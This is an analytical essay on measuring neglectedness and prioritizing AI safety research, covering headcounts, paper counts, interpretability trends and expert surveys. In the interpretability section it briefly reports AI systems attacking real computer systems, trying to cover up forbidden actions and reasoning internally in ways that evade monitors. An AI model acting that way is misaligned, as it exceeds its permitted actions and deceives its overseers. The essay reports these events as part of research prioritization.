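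Commenters on the post defended counting by problem. One described problems as clusters of solutions that share knowledge and contacts, and that can be grouped at whatever level suits the decision. Malaria nets in one village, for example, belong to malaria prevention, which belongs to global health. People can prepare for a broad problem 10 or 20 years ahead, but the best solution will probably have changed by then. Another commenter held that most of the advantage of malaria nets comes from choosing to help the global poor at all. By this commenter's estimate, compared with extra consumption in a rich country, giving poor people cash does about 100 times as much good and giving them nets does more than 1,000 times as much. On those figures, choosing the problem contributes at least 4 points and choosing the solution about 2 more.

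A commenter who worked in biotechnology added that a neglected solution to a popular problem deserves extra suspicion, because many people have had a reason to try it. The commenter was applying to a company that detects molecules with an unusual technology. The company had almost no competitors using that technology, but a great many selling tests for the same purpose.

People can also easily misjudge which solutions others neglect. The post named rainforest preservation as an effective response to climate change that only a few organizations pursued. A commenter objected that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as such natural solutions. Counting the resources devoted to each solution takes more knowledge than counting those devoted to a whole problem, and an outsider can easily assume a solution is neglected because she doesn't know about the existing work on it.

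The solution is still the better unit for someone choosing a research topic now, because she will join one project rather than an entire field. Someone choosing a degree has more reason to look at the broader area.

### Estimating cost-effectiveness directly

John Halstead, a researcher who worked at the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, has argued that people who choose causes rely too much on all three criteria. Because the terms in the 80,000 Hours formula cancel, anyone who can fill them in already has enough information to estimate how much good another million dollars would do. They could estimate that directly, without measuring the whole problem and everyone working on it, and the estimate wouldn't depend on diminishing returns.

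Health care provides the clearest case. According to 80,000 Hours, health services and government agencies in rich countries will spend over $1 million to save a life, while GiveWell has identified charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000. That is a ratio of more than 300, or about 5 points, and it can be calculated without knowing the world's total health spending. That total might help explain the ratio, but if the charities had cost more per life saved, neglectedness would not have justified choosing them.

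Halstead also applies the approach to research, using a calculation by the development economist Lant Pritchett. Employing all the world's economists for 50 years might cost $300 billion. A well-tested program that gives poor households assets and training would have produced about $1.7 of benefit per dollar, or roughly $510 billion for the same money. China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion in additional output. If economists' only achievement in 50 years had been to raise the chance of that change by 4 percentage points, their expected contribution would have been $560 billion, slightly more than the program's benefit.

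The calculation does not use a measure of how neglected economics is, but it depends on the 4 percentage points, which nobody measured. Readers who find 4 points obviously too small can treat the result as a lower bound, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that economists changed the Chinese leadership's mind. The calculation also gives the average value of economists over half a century. A student deciding whether to become an economist needs the value of the next one, which depends on how many are already working.

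80,000 Hours agrees that direct comparison is sensible when the data exist and the options share a common outcome, such as years of healthy life. It uses three factors because direct comparison is often impossible. In original research, nobody knows how long the next discovery will take. In political advocacy, circumstances keep changing, and some fields have no known interventions to evaluate. Research on how to hold people responsible for AI systems has no figure comparable to $3,000 per life saved. Estimating its cost-effectiveness would mean guessing how much a technique would reduce some risk and how many person-years it would take to develop. The number of people working in such an area may be the only input that anyone can check.

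In *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a thesis chapter published in response to Halstead, Michael Plant doubts that the two methods differ as much as either side supposes. A scorer can sometimes rule out a problem without looking at particular solutions, because no solution could work, other people will solve the problem anyway, or the problem is tiny. To rank the remaining problems, she has to put numbers into the formula, and those can only come from thinking about the best solutions she knows. "Poverty is a higher priority than climate change" is therefore shorthand for a claim about the best known ways of tackling each.

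If Plant is right, a score for a problem is an intuitive cost-effectiveness estimate, and is only as good as the scorer's list of solutions. He worries that a scorer who overlooks a good solution will discard the problem and have no reason to look at it again. But he defends neglectedness against Halstead's view that it is just one of many influences on tractability. When returns diminish, scorers need to know how many resources a problem already has to find its place on the returns curve, though they could leave this information out if returns were constant.

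Halstead still sees a role for neglectedness where direct estimates are not feasible. He would rank problems by importance relative to resources, much as Oehlsen compares spending per year of healthy life lost, and then ask whether political opposition, weak incentives or the need for coordination could change the order. This gives a rough ranking without totals. The evidence on research areas may not support anything more precise, and 80,000 Hours now uses a similar approach.

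### Significance, persistence and contingency

Another way to value an action is to consider what would have happened without it, instead of counting resources. William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, used this framework in his book *What We Owe the Future*. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency* summarizes its three terms. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it exists. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much the state of affairs depends on the action, since it might have come about anyway.

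MacAskill and colleagues give the terms exact definitions. Let T be how long the state of affairs lasts if the action happens, ΔT the extra time that is due to the action, and ΔV the extra value. Then

significance × persistence × contingency = (ΔV/ΔT) × T × (ΔT/T) = ΔV

Suppose a campaign persuades a research field to require reports of failed trials. The rule lasts 40 years and does 3 units of good a year. Without the campaign, the field would have adopted it 10 years later. Significance is 3, persistence is 40 and contingency is 10/40. Their product is 3 × 40 × 10/40 = 30 units, the value of having the rule for 10 extra years.

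Contingency is the closest equivalent to neglectedness, since both reduce the credit for doing what others would have done. But neglectedness depends on how many people work on a problem now, while contingency depends on what others would eventually achieve. The campaign can be highly contingent even if thousands of people work in the field that adopted the rule, as long as none of them would have proposed it. A new area with five researchers offers little contingency if companies are about to hire five hundred. Contingency therefore takes account of future effort, which the 80,000 Hours table leaves out, but a scorer has to predict what other people will do instead of counting what they are doing now.

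MacAskill and colleagues use significance, persistence and contingency to help estimate importance, which is how much good would follow from progress on a problem. They keep the existing amount of work as a separate factor that affects how much progress a newcomer makes, so contingency doesn't replace neglectedness. Someone who uses both has to avoid penalizing an area twice for the same people. This would happen if she marked down its contingency because its 200 researchers would soon get the result without her, and then marked down its neglectedness because it has 200 researchers.

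## Checking the scores against counts of people, papers and money

Scoring AI safety on the 80,000 Hours scale requires a count of the people who work on it. In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people did technical research on AI safety and about 100 did non-technical work, such as policy and governance. By September 2025, his estimates had risen to about 600 and 500. He counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half-time on AI safety count as one.

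The staff column of the scale follows the formula 12 − 2 log₁₀(N), where N is the number of people:

| | People in 2022 | Score | People in 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 7.0 | 600 | 6.4 |
| Non-technical | 100 | 8.0 | 500 | 6.6 |
| Total | 400 | 6.8 | 1,100 | 5.9 |
| Total, if the true number is three times higher | 1,200 | 5.8 | 3,300 | 5.0 |

By these figures, AI safety's neglectedness score fell by 0.9 points in three years. If both counts were three times too low, each score would drop by about 1 point and the decline would stay the same. But if only McAleese's 2022 count was three times too low, the field already had 1,200 people then and hasn't grown since.

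That case is extreme, but the two counts cover different things. McAleese starts from a list of organizations. In 2025 he found them with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. He calls each estimate an intuitive guess. His technical list grew from about 20 organizations to about 70, and some of the added ones already existed in 2022. But the 2022 count also included about 80 people outside the listed organizations, such as independent researchers, and the 2025 list has almost none.

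His figures for earlier years are weaker. The 2025 model is built on the assumption that every organization has always had its present staff, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from its founding in 2010. It puts the whole field at about 50 people in 2015, but a reader who was around at the time remembered at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the numbers for past years, and suggested that McAleese was probably still missing a third to a half of the people working today. In that case the technical total for 2025 would be between 900 and 1,200.

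### Who counts

McAleese lists 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He tried to include only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability. Readers found these numbers surprisingly small, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese concedes that companies may have many other employees who sometimes work on safety. A strict count of full-time equivalents would count an engineer who spends one day a week on safety as 0.2, but outsiders can't see how engineers divide their time.

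Academics are harder to find. McAleese estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group at Berkeley, had 10 people, but a researcher there thought it had about 18. The researcher added that many academics do safety research without calling it that or belonging to a safety organization, and that the list omits many Chinese groups. He suggested describing the total as the number of people at AI safety organizations, and McAleese accepted the point.

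Other errors make the counts too high. The 2025 list counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center in Cambridge, but a staff member there guessed that only about a quarter of the center's work concerned the most powerful AI systems. In 2022 a reader made similar cuts across the non-technical list and reduced its total from 93 to 55. Using the lower total would raise the non-technical score only from 8.1 to 8.5.

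80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on existential risk from AI in 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. The ends of that range correspond to scores of 8.0 and 5.6. This uncertainty matters little when comparing the field with a much larger one. Britain had about 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023, which would score 0.3, although 80,000 Hours would leave out many of them because they exist to sell a product. The uncertainty matters much more to someone choosing between two parts of AI safety.

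A spring 2026 review of AI safety hiring found no reliable headcount for the year, but there are some partial figures. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, had 31 people on McAleese's list and 35 by August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money it needed but could not find enough people, even with salaries of up to $503,000.

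Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were likely to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field a year earlier by McAleese's count. If 500 of them found full-time jobs, the field would grow to 1,600 people and the score would fall to 5.6. But senior researchers who can supervise newcomers are scarce, and in a headcount a new graduate counts as much as a potential supervisor.

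Counting money gives a lower score than counting staff. Roughly 30 to 60 grantmakers distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety. In 80,000 Hours' spending column, $200 million scores 5.4 and $900 million scores 4.1. Because 80,000 Hours uses whichever column gives the lower score, it would score AI safety on money rather than staff, even though Barnes describes people as the scarcer resource. These grants exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. There is no usable breakdown of funding for the areas Critch scored, so counts of people and papers are the only way to test his forecasts.

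### People and papers by area

Each organization on McAleese's 2025 list has one label. Adding up the active ones gives a rough breakdown of the technical researchers:

| Label | FTEs | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | About 200 | Apart Research, Google DeepMind |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic, Goodfire |
| Evaluations of what models can and will do | 100 | UK AI Security Institute, METR |
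| Safety of language models | 82 | OpenAI |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | David Krueger's group |
| AI security | 21 | Realm Labs, Palisade Research |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | Vincent Conitzer's group |
| Control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy | 11 | Redwood Research |
| Agent foundations | 8 | Dovetail Research |

The labels are crude. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, while Google DeepMind's well-known interpretability team is counted in the miscellaneous group. Fairness and accountability have no label, because most people who work on them don't belong to AI safety organizations.

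Paper counts cover those areas too. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) examined whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people. They classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted from 2020 to 2025. They used a language model to assign each paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning based on its title and abstract. A second version of the model removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue and gave each remaining paper one main topic.

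The safety count includes only papers on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Papers on explaining or strengthening ordinary models count as reliability. The safety count grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all accepted papers.

Each source leaves out part of the field. Silva and Oduro's figures imply about 417 interpretability papers in 2025. Even if each of the 122 people McAleese lists in interpretability had led three of them, other people would have led the remaining 51. Most of the authors are probably academics and students whom he didn't count. He lists 100 people in evaluations, but only 11 conference papers in six years were on testing for dangerous capabilities. Groups such as METR publish much of their work as reports, which a count of conference papers doesn't include.

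### Critch's forecasts at the halfway point

The year 2025 was halfway between Critch's 2020 scores and his forecasts for 2030. The table sets his forecasts beside the closest available counts. The counts for interpretability, fairness and agent foundations are Silva and Oduro's percentages multiplied by their yearly totals.

| Area | Neglect, 2020 to 2030 | Closest count | Direction so far |
|---|---|---|---|
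| Interpretability | 6 to 2 | About 19 papers in 2020, 417 in 2025 | As forecast |
| Preference learning | 1 to 0 | At most 9 papers on alignment training in 2020, 398 over six years | Probably as forecast |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 4 to 0 | No separate count | Unclear |
| Fairness | 3 to 2 | About 130 papers in 2020, 490 in 2025 | As forecast |
| Accountability | 7 to 5 | 194 papers over six years | Unclear |
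| Agent foundations | 8 to 7 | About 6 papers in 2020, 8 in 2025 | Doubtful |

The result is clearest for interpretability, where the number of papers increased about 22-fold while the conferences grew less than threefold. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) separately counted keywords in 80,814 papers from five conferences. It found "mechanistic interpretability", which means working out the steps a network computes, in 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

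Critch deserves some credit for this forecast, because such growth is hard to predict. Khanbayov and Kurban designed a rule to identify topics about to surge. It flags topics that are new, growing fast and present at several conferences, but not yet large. When they applied it to 2022 data, it flagged 71 topics, but only 19 of them at least tripled their annual number of papers by 2025. It missed interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, because the term was too old to count as new.

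The measured size of the area still depends on the search term. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports database searches that found 1,963 publications on "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2024 but only 23 on "mechanistic interpretability". That difference, a factor of about 85, would change the score by 3.9 points on the 80,000 Hours scale. Critch's definition, making an AI system's reasoning understandable to people, is closer to the broad term. Publications grew under both terms between 2022 and 2024, doubling under the broad term and rising from 3 to 23 under the narrow one.

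For preference learning, the closest category is alignment training, which means training models to behave as people intend. Silva and Oduro give only a six-year total for it, 398 papers. By their count, interpretability and agent foundations made up about 25 of the 34 safety papers in 2020, so alignment training started with at most about 9. The best-known method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that this work has brought a new wave of research to reinforcement learning. The category covers only highly capable systems, so it is a poor guide to preference learning in advertising or film recommendations. Still, Critch's claim that preference learning would not become neglected seems right.

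The evidence on multi-agent reinforcement learning is indirect, because nobody counted its papers separately from other reinforcement learning papers. Reinforcement learning papers at the five conferences rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but the conferences grew almost as fast, so the share of papers on reinforcement learning rose only from 5.6 to 6.1 percent. The part of the multi-agent area that matters most for safety has remained tiny. Silva and Oduro found 19 papers on multi-agent safety in six years, and McAleese's list has 11 people in multi-agent alignment. Critch had doubted that the field would become more civic-minded, and nothing in these counts suggests he was wrong.

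Fairness made up about 40 percent of ethics papers throughout the period, so the number of fairness papers grew nearly fourfold, somewhat faster than the conferences did. This fits his forecast that fairness would become slightly less neglected. The increase was uneven, and at the machine learning and language conferences, ethics as a whole fell to 4.2 percent of papers in 2025 and was overtaken by safety.

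Some subjects within fairness also received little attention. Only 77 of the 4,226 ethics papers name Black or African-diaspora communities in their abstracts. The number of papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, but their share of ethics research stayed between 5 and 7 percent. Silva and Oduro argue that harm to Black people is catastrophic and that AI safety wrongly leaves it out. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Someone who accepts their argument would say society needs far more of this research, and might give fairness a much higher neglect score than 3 despite its growth. The disagreement is about how much research is enough, so more counting would not settle it.

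Accountability's 194 papers have no published breakdown by year, so they can't show whether the area grew or shrank. Of those papers, 93 concern documentation and transparency, 70 ways to contest a decision, and 31 explanations for the people affected. Another 178 papers study auditing, which Critch might have counted as accountability. Even with those included, the total of 372 is about a fifth of the 1,778 papers on fairness, so accountability was the smaller area, as his ranking of the two would suggest. Human-robot interaction, side-effect minimization and computational social choice do not appear as topics.

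Conference papers on agent foundations rose only from about 6 to 8, but their share of all papers fell by half. A few misread abstracts could reverse that result, and a second language model agreed with only 85 percent of the decisions about whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. Researchers in this area also post much of their work on the Alignment Forum, which a conference count doesn't include.

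But the headcount also suggests stagnation. McAleese lists MIRI's agent foundations program, which had 10 people, as closed in 2024, and lists MIRI itself as a non-technical advocacy group with 5. The three remaining agent foundations organizations have 8 people in total, compared with 12 in the two that existed in 2020. The 2020 figure is uncertain because McAleese assumes constant staffing, but losing MIRI's program is serious for an area in which Critch credited MIRI with about half of the world's progress.

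He was right that academic work on agent foundations would not grow much. If the need is fixed, even eight people reduce the shortfall a little every year, but if the need grows as AI systems become more powerful, the shortfall has probably widened since 2020.

### Interpretability after its growth

Counts of people and papers measure inputs, but Critch scored a shortfall, and the two can differ widely. For example, interpretability passes the test of direction more clearly than any other area, yet two of its leading teams have retreated from their original goal.

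Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts interact. This had proved difficult, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced in December that the team had moved to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

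The teams still have useful work to do. Anthropic has trained its Claude models to translate their internal activity into readable text, which can help people notice dishonest reasoning. The company now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. How much this narrows the shortfall depends on the goal. A scorer who wants a complete explanation of each model would still find interpretability badly neglected, while one who wants a dependable warning when a model is planning something harmful could reasonably think the field was getting close and a score of 2 by 2030 was possible.

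Meanwhile the need has grown. People can oversee a model partly by reading its written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning internally. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out what a model was doing internally at the time.

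Suppose that by 2020 interpretability had made 40 of the 100 units of progress it needed, which would match Critch's score of 6. If its progress has since doubled to 80 units, but more capable models have doubled the need to 200, the score is still 6. Someone who looked only at the 22-fold growth in papers would expect a much lower score.

The growth also happened somewhat differently than Critch expected. He thought companies would pay for interpretability once they needed it to develop their products much further. Companies did pay, and Anthropic and the startup Goodfire employ more than half of the 122 people on McAleese's list. But AI models became far more capable without anyone fully understanding how they work. Lindsey's reasons for the team's new priorities are about catching and explaining bad behavior. If that is the main motive for the work, its future depends more on how seriously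 companies take safety than Critch assumed.

Some in the field doubt that full understanding is out of reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually explained this by saying that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, so they trained second models to untangle the first. Cammarata blames the confusion in one famous image model mostly on its design and on weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

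He presents this as a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is not the same as knowing how the neurons produce a decision together. But if he is right, many of the papers in the count were attempts to untangle networks that weren't tangled, and a few people studying neurons directly could reduce the shortfall faster than hundreds of those papers did.

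## Expert surveys that leave neglectedness out

Counts of people and papers measure how crowded an area is, but not how much another grant would achieve there, so some researchers have asked specialists directly. In *Expert Survey*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 technical sub-areas of AI reliability and security on importance and tractability. The survey had no question about neglectedness.

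O'Brien and colleagues grouped the sub-areas into 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to rate them, most of whom had written papers the team had picked as examples of each sub-area. Fifty-three responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose one or more categories they knew well and rated sub-areas within them. They made 546 assessments, about ten per person and about five per sub-area.

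Respondents rated how far they agreed with two statements about a sub-area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the sub-area's core problems, and putting the solutions into use, "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the sub-area's problems. O'Brien and colleagues multiply the two average ratings to get a promise score, which can be at most 25.

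| Rank | Sub-area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing whether models deceive, scheme or manipulate people | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Overseeing what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
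| 5 | Testing for cyberattack skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 76 | Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Practical work on testing and monitoring ranked highest, and theories of why deep learning works ranked lowest. Every sub-area in the category on interactions among AI agents ranked in the top 30. O'Brien and colleagues also list the 15 most promising sub-areas. They describe these as averaging at least 4 on both questions, but two of them average below 4 on tractability.

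All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one sub-area a 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a strong signal that funders have good opportunities. But a typical respondent rated about ten sub-areas within their own specialty, so it was easy to find one they thought deserved $10 million.

### What an extra $10 million measures

The tractability question may partly measure neglectedness. O'Brien and colleagues asked about a fixed sum of money, whereas 80,000 Hours asks what a doubling of resources would achieve. Suppose one sub-area receives $1 million over two years and another receives $100 million, and that a doubling would achieve the same in each. An extra $10 million would be about three and a half doublings for the smaller sub-area but only a seventh of a doubling for the larger one. A respondent who reasoned this way would rate the smaller one far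 more tractable, and anyone who then multiplied the promise score by a neglectedness score would count its low funding twice.

Respondents probably didn't reason this way. They would have needed to know roughly how much money each sub-area already had, and the survey didn't tell them. One result also suggests that they gave little weight to size. Embedded agency, the study of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, is close to what Critch calls agent foundations. McAleese's 2025 list has 8 people in agent foundations and 100 in evaluations. At 80,000 Hours' rate of $100,000 per person per year, $10 million would pay for 50 people for two years, enough to make agent foundations about seven times as large and evaluations 50% larger. Yet embedded agency averaged 3.09 for tractability, while the three testing sub-areas in the top five each averaged at least 4.25. Respondents may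 reasonably have thought that testing was much easier to advance.

A fixed sum also penalizes work that is expensive to start. Access control and interface hardening, which protects a model's weights from theft, averaged 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. The same low tractability score could mean that an area is already so crowded that another $10 million would make no difference, or that nobody has funded it and $10 million is too little to begin. O'Brien and colleagues list nine important but less tractable sub-areas separately, and suggest that governments or very large funders consider them.

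IAPS's *Expert Survey* also concludes that tests for dangerous abilities are "undercapitalized relative to risk", and its web page repeats the phrase. The evidence from respondents is thin. Thirty-one of them favored such tests, and five of those wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent. Open Philanthropy had already given $25 million for benchmarks of AI agents on realistic tasks. The conclusion may still be right, but the ratings cannot establish it, because a sub-area can be important and tractable but already well funded.

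### Rankings that depend on three or four people

The top sub-area has a perfect importance score because three people each gave it a 5. A fourth person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had given it a 3 for importance, its promise score would have fallen to 19.13, and it would have tied for fourth place. If one of the three had also skipped the importance question, the sub-area would have dropped out of the ranking, because O'Brien and colleagues excluded any with fewer than three ratings on either question.

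The usual way to express this kind of uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval. If n people give ratings with mean m and variance s², the interval is

m ± t × √(s²/n)

where t allows for small samples and is about 2.4 for seven raters and 2.1 for sixteen. The formula treats the raters as a random sample of specialists, which they were not, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Feature and circuit analysis, the study of what the parts of a network represent and how they work together, had seven importance ratings with a mean of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Its interval runs from about 1.8 to the top of the scale. Detecting hidden abilities had sixteen ratings with a mean of 4.38 and a variance of 0.38, which gives an interval from about 4.0 to 4.7. We can be fairly confident that specialists consider detecting hidden abilities important, but they could consider feature and circuit analysis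 anything from unimportant to essential.

The published figures for feature and circuit analysis fit only two sets of ratings: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 or 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. In both, nobody gave it a 3; most raters thought it important and a minority thought it nearly useless. The average hides this disagreement and makes the sub-area look mediocre. A funder should want to know why the raters disagreed.

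This matters for interpretability, which Critch scored as a single area. When it was split up, validating and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, and feature and circuit analysis ranked 60th. The ranking is weak evidence for prioritizing the first over the second, because the interval for the first area's importance, 3.8 to 5.0, lies entirely inside the interval for the second.

The formula understates the uncertainty for the top sub-area. Its three ratings are identical, so their variance is zero, the interval has no width, and the score appears certain. But even if only half of all specialists would give a 5, three chosen at random would all do so one time in eight. The scale also stops at 5, so someone who expects a sub-area to halve the risk and someone who expects it to cut the risk by a twentieth might both strongly agree that the reduction is significant.

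Small groups are also more likely to produce extreme averages. If each specialist is equally likely to give a sub-area a 3, a 4 or a 5, the chance of a perfect average is 1 in 27 with three raters and about 1 in 43 million with sixteen. Eight sub-areas in the survey had only three importance ratings, and they rank 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th, with none in the middle of the table. Some of these extremes must reflect real differences, since deep learning theory is unlikely to prevent a disaster within a few years, but luck probably exaggerates the differences.

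One remedy is to add a few imaginary ratings, each equal to the overall average, to every sub-area. This barely changes a mean based on sixteen people but pulls a mean based on three much closer to the average. Across the 76 ranked sub-areas, the averages are about 3.8 for importance and 3.5 for tractability. With four imaginary ratings added to each question, oversight of AI agents ranks first with a score of 17.6, detecting hidden abilities second with 17.5, and forecasting emergent abilities third with 16.7. The choice of four is arbitrary, but adding just two is enough to put oversight of AI agents first.

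The ratings aren't independent either. Respondents chose a category and then saw all its sub-areas. The sub-areas ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th belong to the same category, so their scores probably came from the same three or four people, and one enthusiastic respondent could have raised all three. Respondents were invited because of their research, so some may also have been rating the value of their own work. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias because the survey was anonymous, and they advise readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

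### Sub-areas with too few ratings

The survey ranks 76 of the 105 sub-areas it began with. The 29 it leaves out include every sub-area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. Critch gave accountability one of his highest neglect scores, so surveys of specialists might overlook some areas because those areas have few specialists.

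About a tenth of the people invited to this survey responded. At that rate, if every specialist were invited, an area with 60 specialists would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least three responses. An area with 20 would have about a one in three chance, and an area with five less than a 1 percent chance, so the areas that most need a neglectedness score would usually be missing.

But most of the missing categories are not small. Silva and Oduro counted 976 conference papers on privacy from 2020 to 2025, and more than twice as many on fairness as on interpretability. These counts leave out work published outside conferences, but a shortage of specialists still can't explain why the survey ranked tests for dangerous capabilities, which had 11 papers, and not fairness.

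A better explanation is who was invited and who replied. O'Brien and colleagues spread their invitations fairly evenly across categories and later wrote to 45 more people in categories with few responses, but the replies were still uneven. Each respondent rated about as many sub-areas as two categories contain. If respondents had chosen categories at random, around two of the twenty would have had fewer than three raters, but at least five did. Of the 43 people who described their background, 84 percent named machine learning or computer science as their main expertise. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the many machine learning academics may have favored topics popular in their own field over privacy or fairness. They also mention bias in their networks and people forwarding the survey to colleagues.

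The wording may have contributed too. Someone who studies how lending software treats different ethnic groups might not see much point in a survey about preventing a hundred deaths or $10 billion in damage.

Readers can easily mistake a missing rating for a low one. One of the excluded sub-areas in accountability was how to prevent AI from concentrating power. A year later, the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) placed the centralization of power among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. A funder who relied on the 2025 ranking would have found no research on that risk in it.

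Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Between 34 and 163 people rated the severity of each risk, so no risk was dropped for lack of raters. The estimates were still somewhat uncertain. The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (interval 16.9 to 26.4 percent) and competition between AI developers a 16.6 percent chance (interval 12.0 to 21.6 percent), so the two intervals overlap.

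In the Delphi study, experts judged severity only for risks they knew about, but all of them could pick their top three concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI came 20th for severity and 8th among the top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their specialty more salient, or that the severity scale missed something they cared about. Asking every expert about every area would therefore fill the gaps in a survey like O'Brien's, but it might change the ranking. The Delphi study can't replace that survey because it ranks risks without covering how tractable they are or how many people work on them.

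### An agenda that counts existing efforts

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks projects twice, once without neglectedness and once with it. The team, from the research institute RAND, the AI security company Irregular and several other organizations, started with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met at a workshop, added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers then searched public sources for existing work on the same problems, leaving out student projects and anything too small to make substantial progress.

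The importance ranking uses only the workshop's ratings. The second ranking uses this formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project and prevents division by zero. If three groups already work on something, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value. This is an input-based score much like the 1/R of the logarithmic model, with projects in place of people. The formula gives a team of three and a team of three hundred the same weight. It is also very sensitive to mistakes when there are few projects, because finding one project where there seemed to be none halves the score. Gekker and colleagues could not count confidential work by companies and governments, which is a serious gap in a field as secretive as security.

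The two rankings are very different:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Frameworks to control what AI agents may do | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Hardware that protects models while they run | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Incident response recommendations | 11.50 | 1.00 |
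| Shared collection of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Among the 20 projects with published scores, importance varies about fivefold, while the formula's denominator varies several hundredfold. The cost-effectiveness ranking therefore depends mainly on how hard a project is and how many others are working on it. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the most cost-effective projects as foundational tools that the field lacks, and the most important as work that tends to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. A small non-profit could reasonably use the cost-effectiveness ranking, while a government could use the ranking by importance.

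The importance scores exceed 5 because Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given participants. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4, whereas in O'Brien's survey it counts a quarter more. If projects differ in value by factors of ten, as 80,000 Hours assumes problems do, the converted scale is more accurate. But it also gives each participant's choice between a 4 and a 5 a large effect on the score.

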